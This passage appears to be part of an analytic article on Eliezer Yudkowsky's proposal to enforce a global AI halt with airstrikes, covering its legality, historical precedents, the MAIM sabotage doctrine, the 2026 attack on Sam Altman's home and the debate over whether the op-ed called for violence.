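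But the country can do the same calculation. If it sees that the allies would regret the strike, it may expect them to back down, and build anyway. Nuclear deterrence has the same problem, and the usual solution is to make it hard for leaders to change their minds. Yudkowsky relies mainly on leaders' fear. In his 2026 essay, he wrote that the great powers must convince other countries that they dread superintelligence more than they dislike using military force. Leaders who really thought p was close to 100% would have no reason to back down, and nobody would expect them to, but leaders who thought it was 5% would have to exaggerate their fear.

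Another objection is that governments in a world this frightened would have better options than force, such as spending trillions on alignment or cutting a rogue country off from chips, trade and the internet. It seems right that governments should try these options first, and Yudkowsky agrees in his later writing. But they would still have to decide what to do about a country that already has its chips and can live with sanctions, as North Korea has for years.

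### The law on force

The United Nations Charter forbids states from using or threatening force against another state's territory or independence, so both announcing the policy and carrying it out would be legally doubtful.

The UN Charter's ban on the use of force has two main exceptions. The Security Council can authorise force to keep the peace, and Article 51 allows a state to defend itself against an armed attack. A data centre under construction is not an armed attack. Some governments and lawyers also accept self-defence against an attack that is about to happen, but the traditional test, which comes from a dispute over an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837, requires a need for self-defence that is "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means". A cluster that will take months to finish and years to become dangerous would not meet that test.

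Scher and colleagues nevertheless base the enforcement article of their draft on Article 51 of the UN Charter, arguing that superintelligence could threaten every country so quickly that states may have to act in self-defence before an attack. If they are right about the danger, waiting for the attack would be absurd. But a government could say the same about almost any weapons programme it feared, and one purpose of the Charter is to stop governments from starting wars on that basis.

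A country that has not joined the agreement is the hardest case. Under ordinary treaty law, the members cannot bind it to the agreement's limits. They also cannot authorize each other to bomb it, because their duties under the UN Charter override their other treaties. Yudkowsky accepted in the addendum that most international agreements bind only those who sign them, and called an alliance's declared intention to strike a non-signatory "extraordinary".

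The Security Council offers a way around this, since its binding decisions apply to every member of the UN. Scher and colleagues note that it imposed sanctions on North Korea after the nuclear test of 2006, although North Korea had already left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. If no permanent member objected, the Council could legally authorise a strike on a North Korean data centre, Yudkowsky's example from 2026. It could not authorise one on a Russian data centre, his example from 2023, because Russia could veto it. China, the United States, Britain and France could also veto strikes on their own data centres.

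Whether such a strike would be lawful depends partly on what Yudkowsky means by lawful force. He means force that follows known rules, so that people can predict and avoid it. Russia could predict and avoid a strike that the allies had clearly announced, so the strike might meet his definition while still breaking the UN Charter. Citizens have to obey laws they dislike, but they usually accept their government's authority to make those laws, whereas a country that hasn't signed the treaty has accepted no such authority over its data centres.

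### Osirak and Iran

Yudkowsky offered Israel's destruction of Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor, in June 1981 as a precedent for striking a non-signatory. The parallel is good in that Israel attacked a building that was not yet dangerous, but poor in that Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and Israel did not, so a country outside the agreement was attacking one inside it.

The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned Israel's attack on Osirak as a clear violation of the Charter, but did not punish Israel. The attack is therefore a precedent for such a strike going unpunished, but not for it being legal.

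Yudkowsky argued that without the attack on Osirak, Iraq might well have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait nine years later. Historians disagree about this. Iraq responded to the attack by putting far more effort into a secret weapons programme, which inspectors uncovered only after the Gulf War of 1991. Some historians think the strike made an Iraqi bomb more likely, and that the war prevented it. If so, Osirak is a good example of a strike that only delays a project and makes it harder to detect.

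Scher and colleagues cite a more recent case, Israel's bombing of many of Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025. The United States joined in nine days later, partly to disable the Fordow enrichment plant, which lies deep inside a mountain. Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar, and that round of fighting ended after twelve days. The war did not spread worldwide, which suggests that a strike on a prized national programme need not lead to catastrophe.

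American officials could not agree on whether the bombing had set Iran's nuclear programme back by months or by years. Iran also suspended its cooperation with international inspectors, so other governments knew less about what remained of the programme than before. A similar loss of information would be serious for AI, where most of the difficulty is knowing what a country is doing with its chips.

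Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky explicitly said that the allies should strike even a country that did, but he gave no precedent for such a strike.

### Rules for a strike

The enforcement article in Scher and colleagues' draft agreement supplies much of what the op-ed left out. It allows "Protective Actions" when there is credible evidence that someone is trying to build a superintelligence in violation of the agreement, or is about to try. Except in an emergency, governments should first use trade restrictions, asset freezes and visa bans, and appeal to the Security Council. After that they may sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize its chips or destroy its hardware by military means, with an airstrike as the last resort.

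The draft also bars an attacking government from using a strike to change a regime, take territory or seize resources, and requires it to try to spare civilians. As soon as security permits, the government must publish a statement that names its targets and explains what would make it stop. These rules could reduce the chance of war if the targeted country trusts the attacker to follow them, because a country that expects to lose only a data centre has less reason to use nuclear weapons than one that expects an invasion.

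Scher and colleagues considered leaving all this unsaid, as is common in similar agreements, but concluded that the threat would deter better if everyone understood it and that written conditions would make it harder to abuse. Both reasons are close to Yudkowsky's.

The draft agreement goes further than the op-ed in one way, because it allows force against members and countries that have withdrawn, as well as outsiders. It would therefore allow an American strike on a Chinese data centre, or a Chinese strike on an American one, which Vice said would start a war. To prevent this, members promise not to retaliate against a measured Protective Action or treat it as aggression. This is probably the least believable promise in the document, since a government secretly building a superintelligence would already have broken more important ones.

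Any member may also decide for itself whether the evidence is credible. The agreement's executive council reviews the action only afterwards, and the United States or China could presumably veto a finding against itself. Requiring approval in advance would reduce the risk of mistaken strikes, but it would let either power block a strike on its own data centres. Scher and colleagues chose to allow faster action, and pointed out that no treaty can stop a government from doing what it thinks it must to survive.

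### Sabotage without a treaty

Governments might attack each other's AI projects even if they never agreed on a halt. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the great powers are already in this situation, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then the head of Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers.

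Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state racing to build superintelligence threatens its rivals because it could dominate them if it keeps control of the AI and would endanger everyone if it loses control. They therefore expect rivals to disable the project before it is finished. Rivals would begin with espionage, then secretly sabotage training runs or tamper with chips, then openly launch cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants. Missile strikes on data centres would come only after that, and Hendrycks and colleagues think they are probably unnecessary.

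Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium because militaries want the abilities that would trigger it, and because some state would break its word without the threat of force. Yudkowsky would agree with the second point. They differ more about the purpose of force. Yudkowsky wanted a coalition to enforce one rule against everybody, including its own members' armies. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the arrangement Hendrycks and colleagues propose, each state protects itself, and AI development continues as long as nobody makes a bid for dominance. MAIM is also easier to imagine than the op-ed's coalition because a state doesn't have to believe that AI threatens human extinction to take part; fearing a rival's victory is enough.

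Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make the standoff safer by agreeing on what each step of escalation means, building data centres far from cities, and letting rivals inspect them so that nobody bombs one that only runs a chatbot. They don't think a state could protect its data centres by building them underground. That could take three to five times as long, cost several hundred billion dollars in total, and leave rivals plenty of time to sabotage the construction.

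There are precedents for the quieter methods. Barnett and Scher mention Allied sabotage of the Nazi nuclear programme and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's, though the latter did not stop North Korea from getting the bomb. Hendrycks and colleagues use another case, the United States' serious consideration of crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, to show that leaders think about preventive attacks. But the United States decided against an attack and China tested a bomb in 1964, which shows that a government can find a rival's project alarming and still prefer to tolerate it.

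That may be happening now. American companies have kept training stronger models since the paper appeared in March 2025, and they openly use AI to develop the next ones. The prospect of Chinese sabotage has not deterred them. Part of the difficulty is that nobody has said what counts as a bid for dominance. A rival can see a new data centre by satellite, but AI research is becoming automated gradually, inside buildings that also serve ordinary customers. Yudkowsky's trigger for using force would hit more harmless projects, but a government would know when it had crossed the line.

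*Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that sabotage may become much harder, because AI could improve the surveillance and computer security that protect AI projects from infiltration. If spies and hackers could no longer get in, states could stop a rival only by threatening ballistic attacks, and the resulting standoff would be dangerously unstable. States would then be relying on the same threat as the op-ed, but without a treaty, an agreed trigger or an alliance to issue the warning.

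Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect the standoff to last for decades. They hope states will grow richer and friendlier in the meantime and eventually let AI improve itself slowly, under joint supervision, until it becomes a superintelligence. By then, they want the risk of losing control to be near three in a million, the limit the physicist Arthur Compton set for the chance that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. No developer could honestly claim a risk anywhere near that low today. A coalition that insisted on this limit would have to keep stopping everyone else's projects until some developer could meet it, which might take as long as the shutdown Yudkowsky asked for.

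## The dispute over whether the op-ed called for violence

Yudkowsky mentioned airstrikes in half a sentence of a long article, and that is the part most people remember. Within days, critics said he had called for violence, which he denied. The argument became much more bitter in April 2026, after a firebomb hit the gate of Sam Altman's home.

### Three versions of what he wrote

Vice ran a headline saying that Yudkowsky thought nuclear war was preferable to developing advanced AI. That is close to his view, but he actually asked governments to put preventing extinction ahead of preventing a nuclear exchange, and to accept "some risk" of such an exchange. Someone who speeds to get a dying passenger to hospital accepts some risk of a crash, but doesn't prefer crashing to driving slowly. The headline also left out the threat of extinction, and the preference makes no sense without it.

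The headline may have better support elsewhere. A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum's thread on the op-ed, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, recalled a since-deleted tweet in which Yudkowsky argued that preventing AI would be worth a nuclear war.

Vice's article was less accurate than its headline. It claimed that Yudkowsky wanted the world to "threaten to nuke countries" that went on researching AI. He had proposed conventional strikes, and only in response to building a GPU cluster, not to doing research. But Vice quoted the important passages at length, so a careful reader could have noticed the difference.

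Another common version, that the op-ed called for "nuking data centres", is wrong. Yudkowsky corrected it on 31 March 2023 and wrote that his meaning should have been clear to anyone who had not already heard a false account of it. But some of his defenders misread him too. One wrote in the forum thread that Yudkowsky wanted whatever response was necessary, "plausibly including nuclear". Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that Yudkowsky had mentioned nuclear war only to show how large the danger was, and the defender later withdrew the claim. Since sympathetic readers made the same mistake as hostile journalists, the op-ed's wording was probably part of the problem. Yudkowsky has since said that TIME gave him one day to write it.

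The phrase "bombing data centres" is harder to judge, because an airstrike is a bombing and the proposed target was a data centre. In his 2026 essay on lawful force, Yudkowsky complained that people who put the phrase in quotation marks had invented it, and that it suggests a man with a truck bomb attacking one building while every other data centre keeps running. He had written about governments protecting a ban already in place. When critics called the difference unimportant, he replied that they would not bother to lie about something unimportant.

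He is right that nobody should present the phrase as a quotation. As a summary, it is more often incomplete than dishonest. It describes the method correctly but leaves out who would use it and when, which is most of what people disagree about.

### The remark he withdrew

The mistake about nuclear weapons was easier to make because Yudkowsky had once said something similar. Speaking without notes in early 2023, before he had seen the response to his Bankless interview, he tried to imagine a world that had survived. He asked how the United States and China could have come to sign a treaty under which both would use nuclear weapons to enforce a ban on AI.

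When someone showed him the quotation later, he said he had forgotten it. He explained that he had been picturing a finished world, not recommending a policy for this one, and that he had thought any such policy hopeless at the time. He agreed that the quotation was easy to misunderstand, apologized, and withdrew the wording and the example.

The op-ed came after this remark and is the proposal he stands by. Critics who quote the remark as his policy should mention that he took it back. Still, the remark makes his complaint about "nuking data centres" slightly less clear-cut, since he had talked about nuclear enforcement, though not in TIME.

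### Lawful force and violence

Yudkowsky first replied to the charge that he had called for violence in an addendum on 30 March 2023, the day after the TIME article appeared. He didn't deny that his proposal relied on force, but argued that every law does and that honest writers should say so.

He took this rule from George Orwell and the science-fiction writer Robert Heinlein. Orwell thought that totalitarian governments hid mass killing behind vague phrases so that the public would never weigh the harm. Heinlein thought it undignified for citizens to feel morally superior to the police and soldiers who protect them. Yudkowsky applied both ideas to ordinary laws. Someone who breaks a law may go to jail, and a guard may shoot him if he tries to escape. Yudkowsky thought that anyone who votes for the law should be willing to admit this.

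Yudkowsky thought his critics were punishing him for his honesty, because fewer people would have objected if he had proposed the same policy but called it "strong international measures".

But he also denied that "violence" was the right word for what he proposed. He argued that people who say they oppose violence usually mean force outside the law. They don't usually mean that taxes should be abolished or that nobody may hit a mugger in self-defence. His example was a city councillor who enforces rules against new housing. Yudkowsky thinks such rules are wrong and ultimately backed by force, but he does not endorse shooting the councillor, and he argued that a gunman who claimed the councillor had been violent first would be misusing the word. He did not claim that lawful force is always good or unlawful force always bad, and he allowed that one could make a case for John Brown, who took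 up arms against American slavery.

In 2026 he added a reason why ordinary people care about the distinction. A bullet does the same harm whoever fires it, he argued, but people who learn the rules of a few governments can usually avoid being shot, even when the laws are unjust. They cannot protect themselves this way if any angry stranger might attack them.

That explains well why a police force is less frightening than a mob. It applies less well to a strike on a country outside the treaty, which would probably be illegal even if the allies had announced it. A commenter in the forum thread pointed out that attacking such a country "is not a treaty enforcement mechanism".

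One reply in the thread compared the proposal to the Biological Weapons Convention. If a country had never joined the convention and openly built biological weapons, member countries might eventually use force against it, but hardly anyone would accuse the convention's supporters of calling for violence. Another reply used the example of NATO. People who support its members' promise to defend each other are not calling for nuclear war, even though keeping that promise could lead to one.

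Both comparisons show that someone can support a policy with a violent last resort without wanting the violence, but not that the last resort would be lawful. The commenter who brought up NATO also raised this problem. He asked how NATO adopting the ban and threatening China would differ from the Mafia sending threatening letters to AI developers, and whether it would be different if China joined and the target was Russia. Countries have a well-known procedure for turning a proposal into law, but there is no such procedure for deciding when an alliance has enough members to give orders to the rest of the world. He thought this was a problem for everybody who distinguishes state force from private violence, and it is, though it is a bigger problem for someone whose plan depends on using state force.

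The op-ed called for violence in the sense that a war is violent, but it did not ask any private person to hurt anyone. Much of the later argument came from people using the word "violence" for both.

### The attack on Altman's home

Prosecutors say that early on 10 April 2026, a 20-year-old Texan named Daniel Moreno-Gama threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco. It set an outside gate on fire. AP's *Attorney for suspect in attack at Sam Altman’s home says he was* (2026) reports that less than an hour later he allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters, about three miles away, and threatened to burn it down. Nobody was hurt at either place. Security staff put out the fire, and police arrested him outside OpenAI with a jug of kerosene, according to SFist's *20-Year-Old Texas Man Accused of Firebombing Sam Altman's House Enters Not Guilty* (2026).

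California charged him with attempted arson and two counts of attempted murder, one for Altman and one for a security guard. The state charges carry sentences from 19 years to life. Federal prosecutors added charges of possessing an unregistered firearm and damaging property with explosives. In May, he pleaded not guilty to the attempted murder and arson charges. In AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026), his lawyer blames a mental health crisis and says he had no desire to harm anyone. She had earlier called the case a property crime "at best".

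No court had ruled on any of this by the summer. In June, Maxwell (2026) reported in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* that police were looking for a young woman who had called the accused man's hotel to ask for a late checkout. On 8 July a judge set the date of the preliminary hearing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home appears* (2026). At that hearing, a judge decides whether there is enough evidence for a trial.

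Officials say that Moreno-Gama wrote a document that warned of humanity's "impending extinction", threatened Altman and other AI executives, and encouraged further attacks. If he wrote it, fear of AI was very probably part of his motive, but that does not connect him to the op-ed. None of these reports mentions any evidence that he had read it, and by 2026 he could have met the idea of extinction from AI in hundreds of places, including Altman's own writing.

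His clearest known link is to a different group, PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt. PauseAI said that he had joined its Discord forum about two years earlier but had no role in the organisation. Newsmax's *Man Charged in Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026) reports that he posted about 34 messages there. None openly called for violence, though the group had flagged one as "ambiguous". PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute both condemned the attack.

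Altman responded with a blog post that included a photograph of his husband and child. He wrote that fear of AI was justified, but asked everyone to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". He also suggested that a critical profile of him in the *New Yorker*, published earlier that week, might have played a part.

Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* agreed that violence over AI was wrong but found the request hard to accept from Altman. In 2015 he had called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and in 2023 he had signed the statement on extinction. The columnist, who disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, added that people are less likely to turn to violence if they can restrain AI companies by voting. He also wrote that OpenAI had repeatedly fought attempts to regulate it.

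This is a strong reply to anyone who blames the attack on talk of extinction, because the heads of the AI companies talk about extinction too. It does not answer the complaint about the op-ed, because Altman never wrote about airstrikes.

### Whether the wording contributed

The fullest discussion of that complaint came a few days after the attack, when the podcast host Liron Shapira debated John Alioto in *Did Eliezer Yudkowsky Really Call for VIOLENCE?* Alioto, an independent AI engineer, had answered Shapira's public request for an opponent. Shapira puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 50% and supports the op-ed's policy.

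Alioto's position was milder than the show's title suggests. He said repeatedly that Yudkowsky bore no responsibility for anyone else's crimes and had not called for lawless violence. But he considered the airstrike sentence "violent rhetoric" and thought some people would predictably misunderstand it. He also accused people who fear AI of inconsistency, saying they can imagine every step from today's chatbots to the end of the world but not the much shorter path from violent language to a violent act.

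Shapira answered that Alioto had the emphasis backwards, because the proposal was mainly for a treaty and mentioned an airstrike only as what would happen if somebody broke it. He expected that the major powers would sign, nobody would dare to build a forbidden data centre, and nobody would be bombed. He compared the policy to letting a guard shoot someone who is planting a bomb in the Hoover Dam. Alioto replied that proposing this would also be violent rhetoric, though justified.

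By then the dispute was mostly about the definition of violent rhetoric. Shapira accepted that the op-ed qualifies if the term covers any proposal enforced by deadly force, but he thought that was a strange way to use it.

Shapira and Alioto made more progress when Shapira asked how Alioto would have written the sentence. Alioto suggested "sufficient enforcement" or "a strong deterrent". He agreed that this could still include an airstrike, and said he would have had no objection. Shapira was surprised that Alioto saw such a difference between two phrases for the same policy. Alioto preferred the vaguer wording partly because it leaves room for telephone calls, sanctions and a vote among allies. The printed sentence made no exception for friendly countries or data centres in cities.

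Shapira conceded some of this. He agreed that the United States and China would be acting lawlessly if they alone signed and then bombed France or Russia for refusing. He also said he no longer thought that everyone who called the op-ed violent was arguing in bad faith.

Yudkowsky defended the word "airstrike" by arguing that vaguer language might lead governments to settle for a fine of a billion dollars a year, which a country could pay and then build a superintelligence anyway. Alioto found that worry reasonable but thought intelligent people could understand it without the violent language.

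Yudkowsky, as a private citizen, could not deter an enemy with an explicit warning the way a government can, because he had no military force to back it up. The plain wording in TIME instead let voters see what they were being asked to support. A reader who agreed to "sufficient enforcement" and only later learned that it could mean bombing a nuclear power would have good reason to feel misled. Yudkowsky could have kept the airstrike and still met much of Alioto's complaint by adding a sentence or two on the diplomacy, sanctions and votes that should come first.

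Alioto's claim about cause and effect is the weakest part of his case. He said that people can misinterpret violent rhetoric and that this "has actually occurred", but also that he knew nothing about the accused man's beliefs. A commenter in the forum thread predicted in 2023 that messages like Yudkowsky's would lead to terrorism against GPU clusters or people who work on AI. That prediction looks more plausible now, but one attack is not enough to establish whether the airstrike sentence contributed, or the general fear of extinction, or an illness that might have led to a fixation on some other subject.

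A few days before the firebombing, somebody fired 13 shots at the home of an Indianapolis city councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note reading "no data centers". Platformer reported no sign that the shooter was worried about superintelligence. Many people dislike data centres for other reasons, such as the price of electricity.

### Why private violence would not stop AI

After the attack, some people went further than Alioto and argued that anyone who really expected AI to kill everybody should approve of violence against the people building it, so those who condemned the attack were either insincere or confused. Yudkowsky's 2026 essay was largely an answer to them.

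His answer follows from the op-ed's claim that nobody can stop alone. Attacking one person or company would leave the others running. If Demis Hassabis shut down Google DeepMind tomorrow, Google would replace him. If Google itself gave up AI, its researchers would go to other companies, and those companies would buy the chips, so Nvidia would still sell every one it could make.

Yudkowsky contrasted this with ordinary campaigns, in which a partial victory is worth something. Stopping one coal-fired power station, for example, means a little less carbon dioxide in the air. By his reasoning, stopping 5% of AI research would only slightly delay everyone's death, rather than save 5% of the people a superintelligence would kill.

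Yudkowsky can support a government's airstrike and oppose a private attack without contradicting himself, because the airstrike is useful only if it enforces a worldwide ban. Suppose twenty companies are building dangerous AI and somebody puts one out of business by destroying its data centre. The other nineteen soon take over its customers and staff. But if a ban has already closed all twenty and a single country breaks it, destroying that country's cluster leaves nobody building dangerous AI. Terrorism also makes a ban less likely by frightening the public and politicians whose support it needs.

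Yudkowsky noticed that some supporters of rapid AI development had been taunting their opponents for not being violent, though he added that other supporters had objected. He told young people who were tempted by the taunts that nobody taunts an enemy into doing something that would hurt the taunter. He wanted Altman to have to fear only the law, like everyone else.

Some readers were uneasy that Yudkowsky spent so long on whether violence works, as though it might be acceptable if it did. When asked on Twitter, he denied that it would be and linked to an old essay of his on why the ends do not justify the means for human beings. The practical argument, that murder would not save the world, may still be more useful, because someone who thinks saving the world excuses murder might listen to it after ignoring a reminder that murder is wrong.

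Yudkowsky accepted that leaders of a movement should ask their followers to be peaceful. But he thought nobody could reasonably expect the leaders to succeed every time, since some people in any large population are disturbed. He also thought society should not stop discussing a danger because one such person might react badly. This is a good answer to people who want him to stop predicting extinction, but it does not really answer Alioto, who was asking him to choose different words.

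### Whether it helped his cause

The wording drew attention. A reporter raised the op-ed at the White House the next day, and Jeff Bezos started following Yudkowsky on Twitter. One commenter in the forum thread had predicted that the article would alienate people and make it harder to work with those who were sympathetic to alignment but wanted to use AI. He later wrote there that things had "blown up way more than I expected", and that he could now imagine much more money going into alignment research.

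Others worried that if several years passed without a disaster, the public might decide that the people who had warned of one were wrong and ignore the next warning.

Another forum user tried to find out how ordinary readers would react by sending the article to four friends who did not work on AI, live in the San Francisco Bay Area or belong to the effective altruism movement. Two thought the tone overdone and noticed gaps in the argument, such as the lack of an explanation for why an AI would want anybody's atoms. A third could not see why an AI would want to kill everyone but was willing to trust the experts. The fourth found the article hard to argue with. Even so, all four wanted more safeguards or slower development.

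Even if the four had been a random sample, their agreement would be weak evidence of what readers in general thought. If only 47% of all readers shared their view, all four people in such a sample would still share it about one time in twenty (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). In fact, they were friends of someone who liked the article, knew she was interested in their answers, and were, by her description, unusually smart and reasonable. Nobody asked them specifically about the airstrikes, and she doesn't mention any reaction to the airstrikes in her summary. They might have wanted safeguards just as much after reading a gentler article.

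In 2022 Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg published experiments on whether a movement's extremists help its moderates. Participants read about moderate and radical groups in the animal-rights and climate movements. A radical group made people more willing to support the moderate one, apparently because the moderates looked more reasonable by comparison. But the effect came from radical tactics, such as destroying property, and not from radical demands. Yudkowsky made a radical demand through a conventional tactic, a magazine article. If the result applies to AI, the op-ed probably did little to make the six-month pause look more reasonable.

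Other evidence weighs against violence, although the finding about tactics might seem to favour it. A 2021 meta-analysis by Orazani and colleagues combined experiments in which people read about peaceful or violent protests. Peaceful protest increased support for the cause by about a quarter of a standard deviation, a small effect. Violent protest had no clear effect. This is compatible with the finding about tactics, since violence could make moderates look better without winning anyone over to the cause they share.

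These experiments measured what people thought shortly after reading a few paragraphs, and none of them was about AI, so they provide very little evidence of what an article does to public opinion over three years. According to a survey cited by Platformer, by April 2026 most American voters thought AI was advancing too quickly and that superintelligence would be mostly harmful. Those voters had also experienced three years of chatbots, layoffs and warnings from AI companies.

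Alioto's rewrite suggests a much better test. Researchers could give half of a large random sample the op-ed as TIME printed it and the other half a version with "sufficient enforcement" in place of the reference to an airstrike. They could ask both groups whether they support a ban, whether they trust the people who want one, and whether they think violence against AI companies is ever acceptable. The experiment would show whether the half-sentence that caused the dispute persuaded readers or put them off, but it could not measure the risk that one reader in several million will commit violence.
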